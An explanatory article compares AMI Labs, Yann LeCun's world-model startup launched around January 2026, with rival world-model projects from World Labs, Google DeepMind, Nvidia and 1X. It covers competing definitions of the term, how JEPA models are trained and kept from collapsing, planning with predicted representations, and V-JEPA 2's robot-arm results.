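# AMI Labs and the competing world-model projects of January 2026

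## The launch of AMI Labs and the terms needed to compare it

Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is a research company in Paris that the computer scientist Yann LeCun and several colleagues founded in December 2025 to build "world models". In the broad sense, a world model is a computer program that has learned, from video or other recordings, how an environment looks or changes. It might have learned what a room looks like from its far corner, or what happens to a glass pushed off a table. Axios' *AI's next act*, a news briefing from November 2025, contrasts such models, which predict how things will move, collide and fall, with the language models behind chatbots, which predict the next word.

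That description fits some systems called world models better than others. When AMI Labs said in January 2026 what it would build, several groups were already using the term for systems that do quite different things. They included World Labs (the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company), Google DeepMind, the chipmaker Nvidia and several robot makers.

### Four dates for one launch

Sources use "launch" for different events, which fall over almost four months.

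On 19 November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after twelve years there, most recently as chief AI scientist. In a post quoted in AFP's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025), he said his new company would continue a research programme, also named Advanced Machine Intelligence, that he had been pursuing for several years. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, dates the announcement to 18 November, but the Associated Press (2025) and Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) both give Wednesday the 19th, so the later date is safer.

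LeCun left after Meta changed direction. In June 2025 Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a push for "superintelligence". AFP reports that Meta then placed LeCun under Wang's supervision. The Associated Press reports that Meta began cutting roughly 600 AI jobs in the autumn. LeCun said Meta would be a partner of the new company, though Smith adds that it would not invest.

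AMI Labs was incorporated in Paris in December as PengyouCo SAS, with share capital of €10,000, according to French Tech Journal, which runs an independent tracker of the company. (*Pengyou* and *ami* mean "friend" in Mandarin and French.) Nabla (2025), which makes an AI assistant that writes up doctors' consultations, publicly confirmed the new company on 18 December, when it announced a partnership with AMI and said that Nabla's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, would move to AMI to run it. LeCun confirmed the appointment on LinkedIn the same day.

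In January 2026 PengyouCo took the name AMI and put up a website. TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup* (2026) appeared around 23 January and describes the site as new that week. MIT Technology Review published a long interview with LeCun on 22 January. That month the company first set out in its own name what it meant to build, so January is the natural point to compare its plans with those of its rivals.

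AMI Labs, however, used the words "official launch" for its notice of 10 March. *Official launch* (2026) announces a first funding round of $1.03 billion and offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) called the company "not yet three months old" that day, which fits a founding in mid-December. The company still had only twelve employees, according to a New York Times count cited in heise's *World model instead of LLM*.

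### Who runs it

LeCun is executive chairman. He studied in France, worked in Canada, and then spent his early career at AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey, working on systems that read text in images. He has taught at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook and co-founded its research laboratory, FAIR, which he directed until 2018. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He told MIT Technology Review that he can manage people but does not like doing it, and that he would keep his university post and stay in New York. French Tech Journal says he became chairman in February 2026. That cannot be the date of his first involvement, because Nabla was already calling him the founder of AMI Labs the previous December.

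According to Aleph, a directory of start-ups, the chief executive, LeBrun, built VirtuOz, an early maker of chatbots for businesses, which the software firm Nuance bought in 2012. He then built Wit.ai, a language-processing platform that Facebook bought in 2015. He spent four years as head of engineering at FAIR, alongside LeCun, before co-founding Nabla, where he remains chairman and chief AI scientist.

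AMI's website names five other people in the founding team. French Tech Journal lists their posts and earlier work:

| Person | Post at AMI Labs | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Laurent Solly | Chief operating officer, Paris | Twelve years at Meta, as vice-president for Europe; before that, head of the advertising arm of the broadcaster TF1 |
| Saining Xie | Chief science officer, New York | Researcher at FAIR and Google DeepMind; assistant professor at New York University |
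| Pascale Fung | Chief research and innovation officer, Paris | Senior director at FAIR; professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Mike Rabbat | Vice-president of world models, Montreal | Director of FAIR's Montreal laboratory; professor at McGill University |
| Min Lin | Head of AMI Singapore | Principal research scientist at Sea, the Singapore internet company |

Six of the seven had worked at Meta, five of them at FAIR. AMI had published no results of its own as of January 2026, so most of the evidence for its technical approach has to come from its founders' earlier work at Meta and in universities.

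### What the company said it would build

The website of AMI Labs gives four aims for the company's AI systems:

1. an understanding of the physical world,
2. a memory that lasts over time,
3. the ability to reason and to make plans,
4. safety and controllability.

LeCun's announcement of November 2025 included the first three, in nearly the same words as the website. The fourth had been added by the time the website opened. The home page gives no test or deadline for any of the four, but it lists the fields in which AMI hopes to apply its work, including industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

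The company's aims rest on an opinion about language models that LeCun has held for years. He grants that they are extremely useful for writing, research and programming, but denies that making them larger will bring them to human-level intelligence. In the interview with MIT Technology Review, he argued that they are limited to text, which is made of separate symbols, and have no model of the physical world. In his view, they therefore cannot foresee the consequences of their actions, so they cannot truly reason or plan. His evidence was mostly about physical skills. He said that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours because the teenager already knows a great deal about how the world behaves, and that nobody has yet built a household robot as agile as a cat. He also conceded that the newest chatbots are no longer pure language models, since developers now join them to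 perception systems and problem-solving code. Language models have advanced greatly since that interview, above all in long chains of reasoning and in work that takes many steps, so his claim that they cannot reason or plan is best read as his position in January 2026. His narrower claim that they have no model of the physical world needs separate evidence.

### Acting in a world one cannot fully see

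Most discussions of world models assume an agent (a person, robot or program that acts) and an environment in which it acts. Three terms describe their interaction, and using an unfamiliar shower illustrates all three.

The *state* is the full condition of the environment at a given moment. For the shower, it includes the position of the tap, the temperature of the boiler, the cold water in the pipe, and whether someone downstairs has just started the dishwasher. The bather receives only an *observation*, which reveals a small part of the state, in this case the temperature of the water on one hand. The bather then takes an *action* by turning the tap towards hot. This changes the state, which produces a new observation some seconds later, and the bather acts again. In symbols, the state s(t) and the action a(t) lead to the next state s(t+1), of which the agent receives only an observation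 o(t+1).

A model helps a bather deal with the delay between turning a shower tap and feeling the water change. A bather who responds only to the water on the hand will keep turning the tap during the delay and then get scalded. One who knows the shower can predict the change, and so turns the tap once and waits. A model is *action-conditioned* if its prediction depends on which action the bather takes ("a quarter-turn more and it will be too hot"). A model that predicts only how the water will run if nobody touches the tap can be accurate and still not help the bather decide which way to turn it.

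An agent with an action-conditioned model can also *plan* by predicting where several possible sequences of actions would lead and picking the one with the best predicted result. AMI Labs describes planning as the purpose of its models. Other groups want the prediction itself, for people to look at or walk around in.

### Four terms from machine learning

All the systems in the comparison are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the output is good.

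A *representation* is the list of numbers a network produces from an input. One high-definition video frame is a list of about six million numbers, three colour values for each of two million pixels. A network might reduce it to a few thousand. If the network is trained well, pictures of the same kitchen in morning and evening light get similar representations even though nearly every pixel differs, because the network keeps information about objects such as the table and discards details such as glare. The set of all possible representations is the *representation space*. AMI intends its models to make predictions in this space rather than in pixels.

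A *generative model* is a model trained to produce data such as text, pixels or 3D scenes. The language model in a chatbot is generative, and so are World Labs' Marble, which produces 3D scenes, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces video that responds to the user.

*Self-supervised* training teaches a network without people labeling the examples. The developer hides part of the data, has the network predict it from the rest, measures the error, and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error. The hidden part may be the next word of a text or the next second of a video. Self-supervised training is easy to confuse with generation because language models use both, but a self-supervised model need not be generative. A developer can train it to predict only a *representation* of the next second of video, rather than the video itself. AMI accepts self-supervised training but objects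 to generating the missing data.

A *policy* is a rule or network that turns observations into actions. "If the water is cold, turn the tap a little to the left" is a policy, and a bather can follow it without predicting anything. A policy may also contain a world model. The robot maker 1X gives an example in *From Video to Action*, its account of the software for its humanoid robot NEO. Robot networks usually go straight from a camera image and a written instruction to movements. NEO's network first generates a video of the instructed task, and the system then derives the robot's movements from that video. 1X calls this system both a world model and a policy.

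### What each group had released by 31 January 2026

The field was wider than the groups below. In November 2025 Axios had also counted the Chinese company Tencent among the developers of world models, along with a university in Abu Dhabi that had just announced one named PAN. The main releases stood as follows at the end of January:

- AMI Labs had released no model. In March LeCun spoke of prototypes that could recognise an impossible event in a video, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube, as EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported.
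- World Labs had opened Marble to everyone on 12 November 2025. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), it makes 3D scenes from text, images, video or a rough 3D layout. A public interface for software developers followed on 21 January 2026.
- Google had opened Project Genie, a web prototype built on Genie 3, on 29 January 2026 to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, give a limit of 60 seconds for each generation.
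- NVIDIA (2026) had released Cosmos Transfer 2.5 and Cosmos Predict 2.5 on 5 January as open models, for making artificial training data and for testing robot policies in simulation.
- 1X (2026) had announced its world model for NEO on 12 January, as an update to the robot's software.

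## What each group means by "world model"

The systems on that list are all called world models, but they would do different things with the same scene. Suppose a camera shows a hand starting to push a cup near the edge of a table. The kind of model AMI Labs wants would compute a list of numbers that represents the cup lying on the floor. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 would draw the next frames of video. World Labs' Marble would build the room as a 3D scene that a viewer can explore, but the cup would stay where it was. Many robot networks would output a movement of the robot's arm. Each group has adopted a different part of one old idea, which causes much of the confusion about the term.

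### An idea from psychology and control engineering

Accounts of world models usually start with a 1943 monograph by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, which Quanta Magazine discussed in 2025. Craik proposed that people carry "small-scale models" of reality in their heads, which let them try out several responses to an event and pick one before it happens. A pedestrian, for example, can predict the result of stepping in front of a train without doing it.

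Control engineers separately developed something similar. They wrote equations that predict how a machine will respond to each setting of its controls, then worked backward to find the best settings. From about 1960 they called such equations a dynamics model. LeCun (2026) traces his approach to this tradition in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, and cites a 1962 procedure by Kelley and Bryson.

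Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990, when he proposed neural networks that predict what an agent will encounter next and used those predictions to train the agent. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the term with a system of three networks. A compressor reduced each frame of a video game to a short list of numbers, a predictor used that list and the player's action to compute the next list, and a very small controller chose the actions. In a version of the shooting game Doom, the controller trained entirely in the predictor's simulation of the game and could then play the real one.

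That system combined functions that later groups separated. Its predictor worked on compressed representations, as AMI's models do. Its compressor could also turn a prediction back into a picture, so a person could look at the simulated game, as with Genie. Its controller produced actions, as a robot's policy does.

### AMI Labs: predicting what an action will do

In the January interview *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models*, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he prefers to predict representations because the model can leave out details that nobody can predict. His April 2026 slides define a world model more fully, as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation space.

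A network called an encoder turns the observation o(t) into a representation z(t). The world model then predicts z(t+1) from z(t) and the action a(t). It succeeds if an agent that uses it to compare possible actions completes its task. Visual quality does not matter because the model does not render its prediction as an image.

The slides also list what world models should not be: world simulators, digital twins (detailed computer copies of a particular machine or building), generative models and video generation systems. This list excludes nearly every product that AMI's rivals call a world model. According to the slides, world models should be "action-conditioned predictors in abstract representation space", and preferably differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in the action would change the prediction. This makes it easier to search for a good action.

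LeCun sometimes uses a broader definition. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes a simpler one from the same lecture, in which a world model predicts the next state given the current state of the world and an imagined action. This definition doesn't mention pixels or representations, and Genie 3 comes close to meeting it.

LeCun has not always insisted that a world model be conditioned on actions, either. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data-protection authority CNIL, summarises the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out his programme. The world model in that paper fills in the parts of the state that the agent cannot perceive and predicts plausible futures, whether these come about by themselves or through the agent's actions. AMI Labs also writes on its website as if action-conditioned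 models were only one kind of world model.

The difference affects whether the systems that LeCun's former team built at Meta count as world models. They use a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which is self-supervised but predicts representations instead of generating data. Meta published one of them, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, after training it on more than a million hours of video. A JEPA trained only on video is already a world model under the broader wording, but under the wording of the April slides it becomes one when its developers add actions.

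### Google DeepMind and World Labs: making worlds to look at

DeepMind defines world models much as AMI does, but its models produce a different output. Its announcements of Genie 2 (December 2024) and Genie 3 (August 2025) describe world models as AI systems that simulate an environment, including the effects of actions taken in it. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, each based on a text prompt, the video so far and the user's controls. It therefore predicts the observation o(t+1), whereas AMI wants a model that predicts the representation z(t+1). DeepMind judges the result by whether the scene responds properly to the user and whether an object is still there when the user looks back at it.

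DeepMind researchers also use the term for part of an agent. Danijar Hafner led the work on Dreamer 4, a September 2025 system that learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improved its decisions by practising inside that model. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese account of the field based on an English article, reports Hafner's view that Genie 3 is a world model on its own, whereas Dreamer 4 is an agent with a world model built in. 蒋 reserves the term for the built-in kind and calls Genie 3 a simulator of video games.

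Fei-Fei Li explained what World Labs means by a world model in a November 2025 essay on "spatial intelligence". She wrote that it should generate worlds that stay consistent in their look, geometry and physics. It should also accept many kinds of input, such as text, images and gestures, and output the next state of the world when given an action.

Marble accepted several kinds of input and produced a consistent 3D scene, but Chatellier describes its environments as static and non-interactive. At launch, then, it lacked the interactivity that both LeCun and DeepMind put at the centre of their definitions, and that Li had called for in her own essay. World Labs judged Marble by its geometry, meaning whether a room keeps its shape when the viewer walks round it and whether a designer can export it to other software.

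### The usual meaning in robotics

Robot researchers usually mean the model used in model-based reinforcement learning (RL). In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. In the model-based version, it also has a model of how its surroundings respond, so it can run many of the trials in the model instead of in reality. Gu (2026) writes in slides for a Stanford course that "World model is the 'model' in model-based RL."

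The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, formally defines a world model as a machine-learning system that takes an agent's current state and action and computes a representation from which one can predict the next state or the probability of each possible next state. In symbols, it estimates p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)). The definition doesn't specify whether the model works with pixels, 3D shapes or abstract numbers, which matters less than whether the robot learns its task with fewer attempts in the real world. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, who has worked on robotics for more than four decades, sees world models as most useful as a faster and cheaper way to build capable robots.

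Everyday usage in the field is looser. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* sorts world models into five types, including video generators that nobody can steer, such as OpenAI's Sora 2; video generators that respond to actions, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict; and "latent dynamics models", which include the JEPA family. Robot makers also use the term for networks whose final output is a movement, as 1X did with the software for NEO. A newer name for some of these is "world action model", a network that predicts future observations and the robot's actions together.

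### Renderers, simulators and planners

By June 2026, Li was calling "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Her World Labs essay that month, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, sorts the systems by what they output. It uses the loop of state, observation and action, which Li says gave the term its technical meaning.

| Kind | Output | What counts as success | Li's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
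| Renderer | Observations, as pixels for human eyes | It looks right | Text-to-video models; Genie 3; World Labs' own RTFM |
| Simulator | State, in a form that people and programs can both compute with | Geometry survives inspection and objects obey the laws of physics | Marble, as a first step |
| Planner | Actions | The agent does the right thing next, given what it sees and its goal | Vision-language-action models; world action models |

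Vision-language-action models are the usual robot networks, which go straight from image and instruction to movement.

Li considers the simulator the most important of the three. A program that has the correct state of a scene can work out both how the scene looks and how an action would change it. A renderer models only appearances, so the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from the air but lose their consistent shape when somebody tries to drive between them. She judges that planners have so far worked almost only in heavily constrained laboratory setups.

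This scheme comes from a competitor, and its conclusion favors simulation, which is what World Labs sells. Li does classify one of her own company's models as a renderer. She also acknowledges that 3D data are far scarcer than internet video, and that generated shapes can look correct but pass through themselves or have the wrong scale, which ruins the physics. But the argument for simulators compares an ideal simulator with today's renderers and planners. Any errors in a real simulator's state will carry over into everything computed from it.

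Her statement that nobody can trust a renderer to train a robot is also open to challenge. NVIDIA offers its Cosmos video models for that purpose, and in February 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo adopted Genie 3 as the basis for its driving simulations. Both companies know the objection and have gone ahead anyway, though they could be mistaken.

Li's planner category includes plain vision-language-action models, which have no world model by LeCun's definition. His slides contrast agents that use a world model to search for an action with agents that map the state directly to an action and cannot predict its effects. Plain vision-language-action models belong to the second group.

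### Where a JEPA fits

Li's essay does not mention JEPAs, and they don't clearly fit its categories. A JEPA is not a renderer, because it outputs a predicted representation that nobody can look at, and it is not a planner, because it does not propose actions.

The simulator is the nearest match, because the representation is a kind of estimate of the state. Li, however, asks for a state that both human professionals and programs can use. An architect can measure a wall in an exported 3D scene but not in the representation, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The network learns what those numbers mean during training, and the list omits details by design.

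A JEPA combined with a search procedure becomes part of a planner, and Li counts "model-based systems" as planners. AMI's finished agent would therefore fit her scheme, but the component AMI calls the world model would not, because Li classifies systems by what they give a user, while LeCun's world model is an internal part that users need never see. Adding a fourth category for internal predictors would fix this, but it would also weaken the claim that simulation is what connects seeing and acting, because an internal predictor is an alternative way to connect them.

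### Five hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly on borderline cases. Li's essay gives three: a video model that makes beautiful but impossible flames, a physics engine, and a language model that improvises a game. LeCun explicitly excludes simulators and video generators. The other classifications below are inferences from each group's wording, not positions the groups have stated.

| Case | LeCun, April 2026 | Li, June 2026 | DeepMind on Genie | Model-based reinforcement learning |
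|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model that makes impossible flames | No: it generates pixels and takes no action | Yes, a renderer | No: the viewer cannot act | No: it takes no action |
| Static 3D room | No: it predicts no change | Yes, a simulator | No: nothing happens in it | No: it has no next state |
| Playable generated video | No: it generates pixels | Yes, a renderer | Yes | Yes, if an agent learns from it |
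| Hand-written physics engine | No: it is a simulator | Yes, a simulator | No: it is not an AI system | Yes for Gu, no for Mitchell |
| Language model describing a falling cup | No | No clear place: its output is text | Unclear | Only if it tracks the state |

Li judges a renderer by how its output looks, so convincing flames pass even if they break the laws of combustion. Chatellier does not call video generators such as Sora world models, because their clips are fixed and nobody can use them to find out what would have happened after a different action. By that argument, even perfectly realistic flames would fail. Ranjay Krishna, a researcher at the University of Washington, takes a middle position, calling video models "a poor man's world model" in Tech Brew's *Why is everyone in AI talking about world models?*

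Li defines a simulator's output as a "geometrically, physically or dynamically" faithful representation, so a static room can qualify on geometry alone. Marble also exports collision meshes, which are simplified surfaces that a physics engine uses to determine where objects can touch. The engine then supplies the motion, so Marble and the engine together can show a cup falling, although Marble alone cannot.

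Whether the physics engine counts as a world model depends on whether a world model has to be learned. Gu's one-line definition does not require learning, while Mitchell's formal one does. Li is inconsistent, because she writes that world models "learn the statistical structure of space and time" but includes among them a program in which engineers wrote Newton's laws by hand. The broad sense used for this comparison covers only learned models, so it excludes the engine.

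The language model is the hardest of the five to assess, because we can tell little from its answer about what is inside it. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised replies. The next is a map, which shows where things are, followed by an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets that shows how they move. The highest is a simulator, which can also answer questions about changed conditions, such as what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier.

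On this scale, the answer "it falls and breaks" doesn't prove that a system has a world model, since a look-up table could give the same answer. A tester would have to ask about a steel cup, a thick carpet or a table on the Moon, and keep varying the question until the system could no longer rely on memorised answers.

While LeCun was still at Meta, Mitchell wrote that she knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation in language models. 蒋 cites a 2024 experiment that supports her view, in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when asked for a detour, as one would expect of a system without a usable map. It was a special-purpose model, and today's general ones are far stronger. The experiment shows that a model can give good answers without a good internal map,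 which is a reason to test other language models but doesn't prove that they all lack one.

### The dispute over the label

LeCun said on a podcast in 2026 that "world model" was "quickly becoming a buzzword", ABC News reports. AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, predicted that every company would soon adopt the label.

By July 2026 that forecast looked reasonable. *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* (韦, 2026), a Beijing News report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that companies there defined the term almost exactly by what they were already doing. Zhang Lihua, a founder of the PhysX physics engine, judged world models by whether they obey physical laws. Shengshu, which trains its models on video, wanted one general model that perceives, predicts and acts. The head of Kunlun Tech, which makes video and music generators, declared 2026 the first year of the world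 model. At the same forum, the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua described world models for decision-making as a line of research still being explored.

An investor also told 韦 about a robotics company that had described its practical applications well at the start of the year but was pitching world models three months later. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one unnamed investor, and trade conferences attract firms that want to be fashionable. Companies had begun turning to world models before AMI's launch. In December 2025, the video company Runway presented its new world models to Tech Brew as a natural continuation of its work on video.

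Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objects on other grounds. In a remark that Gu reproduces, Malik credits one paper, apparently Ha and Schmidhuber's, with introducing the term. He regrets that it caught on, because control theorists already had the term "dynamics model" and the new name has left people unsure which definition they are discussing. LeCun's slides support this objection, since they present world models as an old idea from control theory. LeCun does make a large addition to the dynamics model, which is that the machine learns it from raw data, including which quantities to track, but the term "learned dynamics model" would have covered that.

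Mitchell told the writer of the article 蒋 drew on that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI systems lack. In her view, researchers have not settled what such a model must represent, or shown that an internal picture of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence they hope for. She thinks world models will bring real improvements, but she worries that the industry will use the phrase to cover every gap between today's systems and human-level ones.

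### Disagreements about words and about intelligence

One way to separate disagreements about words from disagreements about substance is to drop the term "world model", describe each system by its inputs and outputs, and see whether anyone still disagrees. This resolves much of the dispute. LeCun and Li can agree that Marble makes 3D scenes in which nothing moves, and that Genie 3 makes video that responds to controls. Whether either counts as a world model affects fundraising and publicity more than science. Whether a hand-written physics engine counts as one is also a question of vocabulary.

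Other disagreements remain after the terms are translated. LeCun holds that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions. At Brown, he called acting without that ability a very bad way to act, and possibly a dangerous one. Developers of plain vision-language-action models are betting that a robot can learn good reactions from enough examples without any explicit prediction. How well the robots perform will show who is right.

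LeCun and Li also disagree about what an agent must know about its surroundings. For Li, geometry, physics and dynamics "are the world itself", and they determine both how things look and what happens to them. LeCun wants the machine to find its own abstractions, and he lists digital twins among the things to avoid. His approach discards too much if robots continue to need explicit 3D models to handle unfamiliar places. If they instead learn to plan well with representations that nobody can turn into a 3D scene, Li's argument that simulation is the necessary bridge loses its force for robotics, though architects and game designers would still want such scenes.

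Researchers who favour learned representations disagree about how much detail to keep. In 蒋's account, Randall Balestriero, who has built JEPA models with LeCun, argues that a system should predict only the useful part of its input. He concedes that the greatest unknown is how to tell whether the abstracted information is useful. Hafner doubts that such strong compression is wise. His Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space, so the choice between pixels and abstraction is less stark than in LeCun's list.

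The oldest disagreement is over whether a model can learn about the world from text alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text is a projection of the world, and that a network learns a compressed model of the world by learning to predict the next word. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

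LeCun bases his answer partly on how much data language models and children take in. According to his slides, a large language model typically trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about a byte a second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The arithmetic is right, but one second of vision mostly repeats the second before it, far more than one sentence repeats the last, so the totals do not show how much a child learns from those bytes.

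Researchers also disagree about how many models an intelligent system needs. Chatellier reports that LeCun, in his 2022 paper, supposed that people and animals have a single world model engine in the front of the brain, which they reconfigure for each task, so that what they learn in one setting helps in another. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum calls it a serious misunderstanding to think of the brain's world model as one thing. He thinks people switch between many models depending on the task, including models of what other people are thinking, and he doubts that making today's world models larger will reproduce that. Hafner is more hopeful, and says that a system able to represent the rules by which the world works would already be very close to general intelligence.

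## AMI Labs: predicting in representation space

According to AMI Labs' website, generative training works very well for language but badly for data from cameras and other sensors, much of which is unpredictable. The company therefore builds on JEPA, which LeCun developed with colleagues at Meta and several universities.

### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA consists of two encoders and a predictor. Suppose a developer blanks out some patches of a short video of someone pouring tea. One encoder turns the incomplete video into a representation, and the other, called the target encoder, does the same with the complete video. The predictor receives the representation of the incomplete video, plus markers for the positions of the missing patches, and estimates the target encoder's output at those positions. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the target encoder's actual output.

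Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write this difference, the loss, in a form that simplifies to:

L = ‖ P(E(x), m) − sg(E′(y)) ‖₁

x is the incomplete video and y the complete one. E is the encoder, E′ the target encoder, P the predictor, and m the set of markers for the missing patches. The bars with the small 1 mean subtracting one list of numbers from the other, ignoring any minus signs, and adding up the results. sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training does not adjust E′ to bring the target closer to the prediction. Only the missing patches count towards the loss. The formula does not compare pixels, so the network never has to draw the tea.

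An action-conditioned JEPA learns to predict the representation of the next frame, z(t+1), from the current frame's representation, z(t), and the action, a(t). The loss is the distance between the prediction P(z(t), a(t)) and the actual z(t+1).

### Representation collapse and its remedies

The loss can fall to zero even if the representations contain no information about the videos. Suppose the encoders give every video the representation (0.3, 0.3). The predictor soon learns to output (0.3, 0.3) as well, and the loss is |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.3| = 0, although a tea party and a car crash now have the same representation. Any other constant would give the same result. A video generator avoids this problem because its targets are pixels, which training cannot change.

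V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse, in which the prediction and the target become the same constant, by combining a stop-gradient with slow updates to the target encoder. After each training step, the target encoder's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the main encoder's parameters θ: θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ just below 1. This works in practice, although a constant output would still give zero loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of these techniques, which do not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

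Other developers train an encoder beforehand and then freeze it. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but the world model is then limited to whatever information that encoder keeps.

*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, closes the loophole directly, by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty, SIGReg, pushes the representations of many different images towards a round, bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in every direction, which statisticians call an isotropic Gaussian. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard. SIGReg therefore projects the cloud onto many randomly chosen lines, and on each line measures how far the points depart from an ordinary bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projections match on every possible line, the whole cloud matches too. A collapsed encoder puts all its points in one place, so every projection is a spike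 and the penalty is large. The full loss becomes:

L = prediction error + λ × (average departure from a bell curve over M lines)

In LeWorldModel, M is 1,024 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. *LeJEPA* includes a proof that the round cloud minimises the worst-case error on later tasks the developer does not yet know. Balestriero and LeCun tried the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and report that its core takes fewer than 50 lines of code.

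In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that networks trained with SIGReg do not produce the round cloud it aims for. They also argue that this target is too strict. In a round Gaussian, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction, but the other half of LeJEPA's loss ties the two together. Their looser penalty, PolarReg, matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test after 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Penalising the shape of the cloud therefore seems useful, but the round Gaussian is probably not the best shape.

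### Planning with predicted representations

The search procedure that turns an action-conditioned JEPA into a planner has five steps:

1. Encode the current camera image as z, and a picture of the desired result as z(goal).
2. Draw up many possible sequences of actions.
3. Use the predictor to compute the representation to which each sequence would lead.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between that representation and z(goal).
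5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, take a new camera image and start again.

Suppose a robot represents each state of the world with only two numbers. Its current state is (1, 1), its goal is (4, 2), and it has three possible actions.

| Action | Predicted representation | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | (0, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Move right | (3, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
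| Lift | (1, 3) | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The robot moves right. The new camera image has the representation (2.5, 1.5) rather than the predicted (3, 1), perhaps because the arm slipped. The robot plans its next move from (2.5, 1.5), so the error does not carry over.

Real robots have a continuous range of actions, so the planner cannot try them all. Most of these systems use the cross-entropy method, which draws a few hundred actions at random, keeps the best, draws new ones close to those, and repeats. V-JEPA 2's robot version scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. It took 16 seconds to choose a movement, much less time than a planner that generated video needed.

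Looking several steps ahead is harder because the predictor has to work from its own earlier predictions, so its errors build up. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three possible actions, there are three one-step plans but 59,049 ten-step plans. Yet a planner that looks only one step ahead fails whenever the right first move leads away from the goal, as when an arm has to reach around a kettle.

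### V-JEPA 2: the closest ancestor

LeCun and his AMI co-founder Mike Rabbat were both on the core team for Meta's V-JEPA 2, and Rabbat was one of the paper's two contacts for correspondence. The paper is therefore a fair guide to the work AMI set out to extend.

Its training had two stages. In the first, the team trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters by hiding patches, as described above, in 22 million samples, nearly all of them videos. The videos totalled more than a million hours, most of them from YouTube, and nobody had labelled them for training. The encoder was especially good at recognising movement. It scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos, against 69.7% for the best rival encoder the team tested.

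In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor that takes actions into account. They used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening from one frame to the next. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team gave the network no information about which task the operator was attempting or whether it had worked. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

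V-JEPA 2-AC turns each frame into 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, which is more than the frame's own colour values, of which there are about 197,000. An abstract representation in this sense leaves out some information but need not take up less space.

The team then tested the system on two robot arms, each in a different laboratory. Neither laboratory appears in Droid. They compared the system with Octo, an older vision-language-action model that they had also trained further on Droid. Each success rate below is an average over both laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

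| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

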